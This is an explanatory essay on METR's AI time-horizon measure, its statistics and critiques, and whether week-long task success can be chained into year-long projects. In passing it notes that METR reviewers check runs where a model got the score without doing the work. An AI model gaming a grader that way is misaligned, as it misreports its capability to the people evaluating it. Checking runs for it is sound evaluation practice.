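# Can AI systems that finish week-long tasks finish year-long projects? Chaining short tasks, and the gap between benchmark and real task lengths

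## What does it mean to say that an AI can do a week-long task?

Researchers often describe what an AI system can do as a length of time. On this measure, a system can do week-long tasks if it succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person a working week, however long the system itself takes. By late 2026 the strongest systems had reached roughly that level on tests of software work, which raised the question of whether a system that finishes week-long tasks can also finish a project that would take a person a year.

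One argument is that an AI system that can finish week-long tasks could finish a year-long project by chaining, which means working through fifty or so week-long pieces, some in sequence and some in parallel. An objection is that the week-long tasks in AI tests are more like the trial exercises employers set for job applicants than a real week on the job, so success on them doesn't show that a system can do the pieces of a real project. Both sides use the same numbers, and much of the disagreement depends on how those numbers are produced.

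Most estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which uses human working time as a common scale for comparing models from 2019 to 2025. Until then, researchers had mostly compared scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and each benchmark was useful only until models got nearly everything right.

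### Timing the humans, running the agents

A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of a software developer's work, lasting from one to 30 seconds. Another 97 were programming, machine learning and security problems lasting from one minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine learning research problems with a fixed rating of eight hours. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the conversion rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a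 graphics chip. All of these are benchmark tasks, which means they are self-contained and fully specified, and a program scores the result.

To find the human times, METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. They mostly get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and they start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. The original study used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person raises less than they would the ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

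The calculation excludes failed attempts, though only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the tasks of a minute or more succeeded. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a 2025 podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein conceded that a competent person's failure is evidence that the task is harder, but said that using that evidence properly would take more attempts per task than METR had.

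METR then gives the model the same tasks, running it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. The original study ran each model about eight times on each task; METR now runs it six times. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is based on human performance. For the eight-hour research problems, it is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for cases where the model got the score without doing the work.

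### Reading the curve

Models pass most of the very short tasks and few of the very long ones. METR fits a logistic curve to this pattern, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success to near zero as tasks lengthen. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of task length, so that every doubling covers the same distance: going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten to twenty. In symbols,

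p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the task length and p the predicted chance of success. The fit picks h and β separately for each AI. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls away, and the 80% time horizon is simply the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient example. METR's first figures for it, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported on the forum LessWrong, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Two points are enough to fix the curve. They give a β of about 0.56, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57. The rest follows by arithmetic:

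| Task length | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since METR's suite had no 40-hour tasks at the time. Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, so a model has some chance at tasks far beyond its 50% horizon and a real risk of failure on tasks far below it. GPT-5's 80% horizon is between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about seven to ten hours. Saying that it "can do a week-long task" then means that it succeeds at about half of tasks that take a working week and about 80% of those that take a working day.

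Requiring higher reliability shrinks the horizon much faster. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute. That figure only illustrates the formula. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken tasks would swamp the result. But very high success rates matter to anyone who wants to string fifty tasks together, and METR has the least evidence about that part of the curve.

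A 50% success rate at a given task length could mean that the model always solves half of the tasks and never the rest, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its measurements, reports a result between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest, so trying again helps only with the inconsistent third.

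### Two misreadings

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how many hours it would take a person. METR leaves the AI's own running time out of the calculation, although the time horizon is easily mistaken for the length of time an AI can work by itself. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, because they often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error. Running unattended for a week does not show that an agent has a week-long horizon, because it may have spent the week on something a person would finish in an afternoon.

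METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it is also a mistake, and a common one, to read the horizon as a claim about jobs in general. In the AXRP interview, Rein gave three reasons for choosing these fields: their skills matter most to the dangers METR worries about, AI developers concentrate on them, and a program can check the answers. In other fields, METR has found similar exponential growth but very different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Even for software, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a professional's full day of work, much of which involves other people and goals that no program can score.

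### What counts as one task

A horizon also depends on what METR counts as a single task, which must be a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Searching a ten-million-word text for a few items is not a long task either, because many people, or many copies of an AI, could each search a few pages. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

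METR's rule distinguishes a chain of unrelated tasks from a single long task. Suppose a company wants fifty unrelated small programs, each a week's work. The order would fill a programmer's year, but the rule counts it as a week-long task done fifty times. An AI with a week-long horizon already has the ability to do this kind of chaining, though at 50% reliability it would deliver only about half of the programs.

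Now suppose that the company wants one large program whose parts must all work together, and that a design decision made in February turns out in June to have been wrong. This is a year-long task in METR's sense, and success at week-long tasks does not automatically mean an AI can do it, because the project is not just a series of separate week-long tasks. The argument for chaining has to be that work which does not split trivially can still be split with effort. Somebody would have to divide the project, write a specification for each piece, and write down what the debugger in METR's example carries in memory. METR's rule allows for this, because it excludes only the easy divisions.

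### From under an hour to a working week

When METR first published its measure, in March 2025, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's later tables list its horizon as 56 minutes, with a confidence interval (the range in which the true value plausibly lies) of 28 to 94 minutes. The earliest model in the study, GPT-2 from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon grew exponentially between the two models, doubling about every seven months.

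Models soon began to outgrow the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. On the new suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under three hours to just over twelve. The estimate for GPT-5, the same model as in the example above, rose 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, mainly because the tasks had changed. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one.

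The measurements then became less reliable for the most capable models. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) said that she did not take the specific number literally. The benchmark was nearly saturated, and a model that passes almost every task provides few of the failures needed to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite.

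METR's remedy was a harder set of tasks, which it introduced on November 20, 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original. It also includes more open-ended work that calls for judgment, at which the models did worse. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

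Talk of week-long tasks is based on that figure. A working year is about fifty times as long as a working week, which is between five and six doublings. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a year in about twenty months. If chaining works, year-long projects would be possible without that wait.

### How firm are the hours?

Much of the uncertainty comes from the small and uneven set of tasks. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) pointed out that before the November update, about 230 tasks covered lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, with none above 30, so the kinds of task that happened to be common at a given length strongly influenced the estimates. The resulting intervals often extended by a factor of two in each direction.

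The scale itself may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about two and thirty minutes, so moving from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was much easier for an AI than moving from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range the relation was nearly linear, which is somewhat reassuring for the longer tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian had only the 228-task suite, and they advise checking the relation again whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks.

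The human times are the least certain part of the measurement. METR treats each one as exactly known, although it typically rests on about four attempts, and for 29% of the 228 tasks it is an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, carried this uncertainty through to the final results. Random error in the human times widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by only 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which Rein had said would be nice to do, made the tasks longer than METR had recorded and raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Systematic error had the largest effect. If the people METR timed were all faster or all slower than typical, by as much as individuals usually differ from one another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3.

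Doubling times changed far less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to its more skilled people, whose faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This bias could change the slope, and METR's published data can't be used to test for it.

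Faisal notes that the human times in the November suite are mostly estimates, so this kind of error is more of a worry for week-long tasks than it was for hour-long ones. If a 40-hour horizon is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true horizon could be anywhere from about two working days to more than two working weeks. An error of that size would shift a forecast of when AI will reach a given horizon by only about four months at the current pace. It matters more to someone planning a chain today, who could need anywhere from about 20 to more than 100 pieces to cover the same year of work.

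## Why might week-long successes add up to a year-long project?

The case for chaining starts from how people do long projects. A programmer who spends a year building a product works on one thing this week and another the next, and relies on plans, notes and colleagues to make the weeks add up. If an AI system can do the work of any one of those weeks, it is hard to see what would stop it from doing fifty of them. Spelled out, the argument runs:

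1. An AI system can complete tasks that take a skilled person a week.
2. Somebody can divide a year-long project into about fifty such tasks and write a specification for each, so that a worker who has only the specification can do the task.
3. The AI system can also do the dividing, the specifying and the fitting together, because that work comes in pieces of a week or less.
4. The system completes the pieces reliably enough, or catches enough of its own failures, for the finished parts to work together.
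5. So the system can complete the year-long project, even if it never gets any better at single tasks.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise. People who find chaining obvious tend to think of the first premise and the conclusion and skip the premises in between. Even the first premise is doubtful if benchmark tasks resemble work trials more than real work.

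A bolder version of the argument is that if an AI system can do a simple machine learning project, then perhaps several hundred thousand copies of it, working together, could write papers as good as a senior researcher's. Chaining alone isn't enough for this, because it only turns many short pieces of work into one long one. A senior researcher's paper differs from a beginner's in quality as well as size, starting with the choice of question. Running a huge number of projects and keeping the best might make up some of the difference, if somebody can tell which ones are best.

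### Why longer work is easier to share out

A long project may divide into week-long tasks even though short tasks mostly don't divide at all. Cotra, in the March 2026 essay that reported Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, argued that work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Her example of an hour's work is debugging one failing test. Nobody would have one person read the error message and another change the line of code, because each step depends on everything before it and on the exact state of the program. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, does have parts, but they depend on each other. Whoever writes the rules of the game soon needs to know how the graphics work, so one person will probably finish it faster than a team.

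Splitting up a project starts to be worthwhile when it involves about a month's work. In an online shop, for example, one person can build the checkout while another builds the screen for managing stock. At this size, a design document that explains how the parts fit together saves more time than it takes. Teams almost always split up projects that would take one person several years. Cotra suggests that most software projects of many months may be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". She allows for exceptions, such as a mathematician who struggles with one hard conjecture for a year before breaking through.

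If an extreme version of this is true, the size of a project stops mattering once AIs can complete tasks of a certain length. Cotra uses 80 hours as an illustration. Manager AIs would spend their working week deciding how to divide up the current goal, worker AIs would each carry out a piece, and all of them would keep records good enough that no single agent had to hold the whole project in memory.

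Suppose that in one week a manager in such an arrangement can plan and assemble the work of twenty workers who each do a week-long task. One manager then covers a 20-week project. A manager over twenty such managers covers 400 weeks, about eight years of one person's work, and one more tier brings the total to 160 years. Management adds just over 5% to the work, and no agent does a task longer than a week. But the calculation assumes the disputed point, that a week is long enough to plan the work below, even for the top manager, whose plan has to cover 160 years of work.

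Cotra herself thinks the scheme probably won't fully work, because people on a project gain a lot from understanding the whole of it. She does expect it to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because AI agents are much cheaper and more patient than people and can therefore do far more documentation and task-tracking than a human team does. Her condition, that agents complete 80-hour tasks consistently, is also stricter than what METR has measured so far. The strongest models at the end of 2026 complete about half of 40-hour tasks.

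### Solo time and team time

If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, the hours one person would need to finish them alone are a poor guide to how hard they are. METR's horizons use this measure, called solo time. Cotra reports that Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, proposed looking instead at team time, the calendar time a large team would need.

Cotra illustrates the difference with a school arithmetic test. One child who takes thirty seconds a question needs 50 minutes for a hundred questions. A hundred children with one question each would finish in thirty seconds, which better describes how hard the test is. METR already refuses to count such a test as a 50-minute task, under its rule against work that splits trivially. Team time gives the same result without a special rule, and it also works for projects that take effort to split. It roughly measures the longest run of steps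 that have to happen one after another, plus the time the team loses to coordination. For example, if debugging one failing test takes an hour, adding people doesn't make it faster.

So far, the choice between solo time and team time has hardly mattered. When Cotra wrote, METR's tasks took from one second to perhaps 20 hours, and the two measures were very similar over that range. They could diverge quickly on longer tasks, which would change the shape of METR's curve.

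Suppose the length of task that AI systems can finish, measured by how long the task takes a team, doubles every 3.6 months. A 40-hour task takes a team about as long as it takes one person. A project that takes one person 2,000 hours, about a working year, might take a team only ten weeks, or 400 hours, though that figure is invented. Growing from 40 hours to 400 in team time takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year. If solo time doubled at the same rate instead, growing from 40 hours to 2,000 would take about 20 months. Progress that is steady in team time would therefore appear to speed up when plotted in solo time.

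Whether the speed-up continues depends on how quickly solo time grows relative to team time. If team time doubles whenever solo time quadruples, the solo-time horizon doubles every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, which is faster but still exponential. For growth to be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, projects must become easier to divide among a team as they get bigger. Cotra thought that if Cunningham's conjecture was true, solo-time horizons should start to grow superexponentially around the time she was writing.

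Nobody has team times for METR's tasks, and they would be expensive to collect. For the longest projects, even solo time is partly hypothetical. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that every task in its suite is self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project unaided. None of METR's tasks involve back-and-forth with a person, so its data can't be used to tell which.

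### A threshold called T

In the extreme case, team time stops rising. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that at some horizon T, an orchestrator (an AI that plans work and hands it out) should be able to cut a project of any length into T-hour pieces. An AI system that reached T could then do projects much longer than T, and its horizon on well-specified tasks would "just go vertical". The commenter made an exception for tasks that need a lot of computing power, and tentatively guessed that T is about eight hours for most tasks.

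The commenter finds it hard to picture there being no task length T beyond which an AI could finish longer projects by chaining shorter tasks. In that case, an AI could do every eight-hour task and still get stuck on some week-long problem until a person stepped in. If that person's contribution took less than eight hours, the AI should have been able to make it. If it took longer, the problem must contain a piece of work longer than eight hours that nobody can break up.

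Cotra's mathematician may be working on such a lump. A person's help can also be quick only because she already knows so much. An engineer who has spent six months on a project might unblock it in five minutes with a remark that a newcomer could make only after weeks of reading. METR times people who start without context, so on its scale the engineer's five minutes could count as a task of several weeks.

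The 2026 results also suggest that eight hours is too short, at least if a 50% success rate is enough. Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed that length in February, but by November the longest horizon had doubled less than twice more, and Newsroom America describes METR's new results as a continuing exponential. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. METR's earlier *Time Horizon 1.1* update (2026) found almost the same figure, 109 days, for models released since 2024 on its original tasks.

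On METR's enlarged set of tasks, though, the same calculation gave 89 days, and METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. A change of tasks can therefore hide a modest acceleration or make one appear where there is none, but it would be less likely to hide a jump to horizons of years.

A defender of T can answer that the threshold is a week or a month rather than a day. Or an orchestrator may need pieces that succeed far more than half the time, in which case the 50% horizon would pass T well before horizons began to rise almost vertically. And a model that could manage a team of copies will show this in a test only if the harness lets it launch them.

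T could also vary by kind of work. Chaining may become useful first at AI companies, because their field moves so fast that few of their projects probably last much more than a year, and most may take less than six months. If this guess is right, an AI system that could chain its way through six months of work could do most of what such a company does, even if it could not complete the decade of work needed to develop a new aircraft.

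### Two arguments that do not depend on dividing the work

Forecasters also expect superexponential growth for reasons unrelated to dividing up a project. One argument is that a superintelligent AI system would outperform people at everything, including projects of every length, so it would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth can't reach infinity by a finite date, so if superintelligence arrives by one, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relied on this reasoning in its timeline model, and METR calls it a good argument in its note on limitations.

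The argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that superintelligence is coming. Someone less sure of that could take the same mathematics as a sign that the current path doesn't lead to superintelligence. The argument also gives no cause for the acceleration, and so no basis for predicting when it will happen.

Superintelligence does not clearly require an infinite horizon on METR's definition either. A system with a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person a million years has a finite horizon, and few people would deny that it was superintelligent. AI could overtake people at a much shorter horizon, because METR's human times come only from successful attempts. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, so it would be a seven-year task by METR's method, even though many skilled mathematicians had failed to prove it and almost nobody could have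 done so in a lifetime. An AI that succeeded at half of such tasks would be well ahead of nearly all mathematicians.

A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected to superexponential trends in general, calling them "unphysical" and exponential growth the usual right choice. Exponential growth is a reasonable default, but the objection doesn't address any particular reason for expecting a change. Superexponential trends also don't all reach infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings together take 36 months, so the horizon goes from a week to infinity in three years. If the doublings instead take 3.6 months, then half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, their total has no limit and the horizon stays finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical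 study of AI that helps to improve AI, describes this kind of growth, faster than exponential but always finite, as important but neglected.

Even if doublings keep getting faster, the horizon would reach a year-long project only slightly sooner. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would grow from a week to a year in about 16 months instead of 20.

The other argument is that each tenfold increase in task length adds less difficulty than the one before. According to the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, people manage long projects with general skills such as memory, organisation and planning, which let them break a big project into smaller goals. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years by working on one stage at a time, from programming the website to raising money and hiring staff. An AI system with these general skills should need few new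 ones to work for longer. The AI Futures Project therefore expects the step from one second to one day to require more new skills than the step from one year to 100,000 years, although both multiply the length by roughly 100,000.

This claim is about what a single agent has to learn, so it is separate from the case for chaining. It could be true of the mathematician's conjecture, which can't be divided among agents. Chaining could work even for agents that plan poorly, as long as something else does the planning.

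The evidence that difficulty grows more slowly as tasks get longer comes mostly from people. Someone who does well in a week-long work trial usually does well in the job for years, which suggests that years of work require few skills that a week of work doesn't. For AI systems, success in a trial is much weaker evidence, since they can already pass many work trials for jobs they can't do.

Even if fewer skills are left to learn, each may also take longer. The AI Futures Project itself says long tasks are hard to train on because each attempt takes so long. Playing a ten-hour video game a billion times takes ten billion hours, and no company can have its AI practise founding a business a billion times a day. If the remaining skills are slower to learn, that could cancel out the benefit of having fewer of them.

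The record so far offers little support for either argument. METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Jacob Hilton, writing on LessWrong, thinks it unreasonable to give even 5% weight to a superexponential fit of METR's measurements. But the threshold version of chaining also predicts steady growth until the horizon reaches T.

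Forecasts depend heavily on which view is right. METR notes that the AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets, and that changing it can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050. METR says it has little data on what the value should be.

### Does difficulty level off?

The claims about thresholds and tapering difficulty can be restated as claims about the shape of one curve. Nguyen and Fithian estimated that curve in their reanalysis of METR's results. In the simpler of their two models, the chance p that an AI completes a task of length t follows

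log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the AI's ability, β is a constant that all the AIs share, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian let it be any smooth curve that never falls.

An AI's 50% horizon is the task length at which f equals α/β. A given gain in ability lengthens the horizon a little where f is steep and a lot where f is nearly flat. If there is a threshold T, f is flat from T onward. If instead each tenfold increase in length adds less difficulty than the last, f keeps rising but gradually flattens.

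After the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, the fitted curve climbs again in nearly a straight line up to about 30 hours, where the data end. On tasks held back from the fitting, both of Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted success better than a straight line did on all twelve scores they used. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, which the flat stretch affects most.

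This is evidence against difficulty tapering off steadily as tasks get longer, at least up to about a day of work. Difficulty began to climb again on tasks longer than half an hour, so a researcher who had only the shorter tasks might have wrongly concluded that length had stopped mattering. If future results show a flat stretch, difficulty could rise again after that too.

The curve also shows no sign of a threshold at eight hours, but the evidence is weak because METR has few tasks that long and had to estimate how long most of them take. METR excludes work that is trivial to split into shorter tasks, so its suite lacks the projects that would be easiest to chain.

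The reanalysis contains no evidence about tasks of several weeks. Nguyen and Fithian say there is no prior reason to expect longer tasks to stay on the straight line, and that the curve could again turn unusually flat or steep. They sketch a hypothetical curve beyond one day to illustrate this. Chaining predicts a long flat stretch there. A steep stretch would suggest that long projects require something that short ones don't, such as keeping track of months of earlier decisions.

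If difficulty levelled off as benchmark tasks got longer, the cause might be how the tasks were built, and long projects at work might not follow the same pattern. It is easier to write a long task than a hard one. A benchmark designer who needs a 200-hour task can add more levels to a video game, or more file formats to a converter, without making any part of it harder.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's estimated ability α. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have inadvertently charted ability, and hours only approximately. Ability and hours have moved together because f has been close to a straight line over most of the range. If f goes flat somewhere beyond a week, they will stop moving together, and a small gain in ability could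 take an AI system from week-long tasks to year-long ones.

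## How do errors build up over a chain of tasks?

Suppose a year-long project is a chain of fifty week-long tasks, and an AI system has a 50% chance of completing each one, which is roughly the success rate of the strongest models on benchmark tasks of that length. Suppose also that every task must succeed, that each succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that nobody checks or repairs the work. The chance of finishing the project is then 0.5^50, or about one in 10^15. To have a 50% chance of finishing, the system would have to complete each task about 98.6% of the time.

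Nobody knows how close current models are to a 98.6% success rate on week-long tasks, and finding out would take a lot of work. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. For week-long tasks, timing one person on each would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

The figure of one in 10^15 is not a forecast, because real projects break all of the assumptions behind it to some degree. The result changes by many orders of magnitude depending on how they break them.

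### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord asked why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by repeating the process. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he answered that an agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row.

Ord put this in terms of a hazard rate, which is the chance of a fatal error per unit of task length, given no such error so far. The simplest assumption is that the rate is a constant, λ. Let S(t) be the chance of getting through a task of length t. Each further short stretch of work, dt, removes a fraction λdt of that chance, so dS/dt = −λS, and therefore

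S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ = ln 2 / λ is the 50% horizon. The horizon behaves like the half-life of a radioactive substance: every additional T₅₀ of work halves the chance of success, and doubling the length of a task squares it. The task length at which the agent succeeds with probability q is

T_q = T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5

For q = 0.8 this gives 0.322 × T₅₀, so the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon.

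If the hazard rate is constant, splitting a project into shorter tasks doesn't change the chance of completing it. A one-hour task is as risky as six ten-minute tasks. A system with a 50% horizon of one week has a one-in-10^15 chance of completing a fifty-week project, whether it takes the project whole or in fifty pieces. A system that completes 98.6% of week-long tasks already has a 50% horizon of fifty weeks. Chaining can therefore help only through something that happens between tasks, such as a check, another attempt or a fresh start.

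Ord found that the formula fitted METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. The people METR timed did better than the formula predicts. They succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better than AI agents at repairing their earlier mistakes, but Ord also noted that pooling people of different abilities would produce the same pattern.

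### What the 80% horizons imply

The ratio of an AI's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon is a quick test of the constant hazard rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a ratio of about 4, which Ord thought close enough to 3.1 given the noise in the data. A few months later, GPT-5's first figures of 137 and 25 minutes gave a ratio of 5.5. Most of the models that METR measured in early 2026 are further still from 3.1:

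| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Predicted success at 50 times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 6 h 30 min | 47 min | 8.3 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (March 2026) | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 | 5% |
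| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 | at least 3.5% |

The last column extends METR's logistic curve, which in terms of the 50% horizon h and the ratio R is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), with b = ln 4 / ln R

For GPT-5, b is 0.81, which gives a success rate of about 4% on a task fifty times as long as the horizon. The constant hazard rate gives one in 10^15. The two curves are hard to tell apart near the horizon, where METR has data, but they differ by a factor of tens of trillions at the length that matters for a year-long project. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents, describes whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks as an open problem.

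The ratios are uncertain. METR warns that its curve has too few parameters to fit the 80% horizon separately, so a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model starts passing more of the very long tasks. This is why Claude Opus 4.6, the least dependable model in the table relative to its horizon, has the best predicted success in the last column. The ratio also depends on the tasks, and GPT-5's was 6.7 on METR's enlarged suite. At the highest ratio in the table, a model with a 40-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about four hours.

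### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the shape of the curve

A ratio well above 3.1 could mean that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao also quotes a 2026 piece in which Ord gives up the constant hazard rate for one that declines as the task goes on.

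In a hypothetical set of tasks, half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard rate is constant within each task. At ten hours, the agent completes 93% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, for an average of 47%. At twenty hours, the average is still 44%. If all tasks had the same constant hazard rate, the average at twenty hours would be 47% squared, or 22%. The average falls slowly after the tenth hour because the agent has already failed almost all the hard tasks and its success on the easy ones declines slowly, not because it has become more careful.

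Zhao proves a general version of this. Whenever the ratio is four or more, a logistic curve like METR's could come entirely from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, if the rate differs from task to task. Rates that rise within each task could produce the same curve. Ord had mentioned the problem in a 2025 footnote.

Taken literally, GPT-5's logistic curve gives it a 4% chance of completing a job fifty times as long as its horizon in one go, while the multiplication above gives it one chance in 10^15 of completing the same job in fifty pieces. Dividing a job into pieces shouldn't make it that much harder. The estimates differ because the 4% is an average over many jobs, and nearly all of it comes from jobs that are easy from start to finish, whereas the multiplication assumes that every project is a random mix of easy and hard pieces. Real projects fall somewhere in between, and the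 curve doesn't show where.

### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Researchers can learn more about what happens inside a task by scoring every step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, began with Ord's arithmetic, counting steps instead of minutes. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error, the number of steps it can do with an overall success rate s is

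H = ln s / ln p

At s = 0.5, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a task of 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can complete 693. That gain of 0.9 percentage points would look like stagnation on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. In the fifty-week chain, raising the success rate on each week-long task from 98.6% to 99.3% would double the length of project that the system finishes half the time.

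Sinha and colleagues then tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

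One cause of the decline in accuracy was the models' own errors. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Using a larger model fixed the decline caused by the record's length, but not the decline caused by the errors in it. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect of errors, even when every previous answer in the record was wrong. For the other models, deleting all but the most recent turns helped. Asking them to recheck their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because they made new errors while checking.

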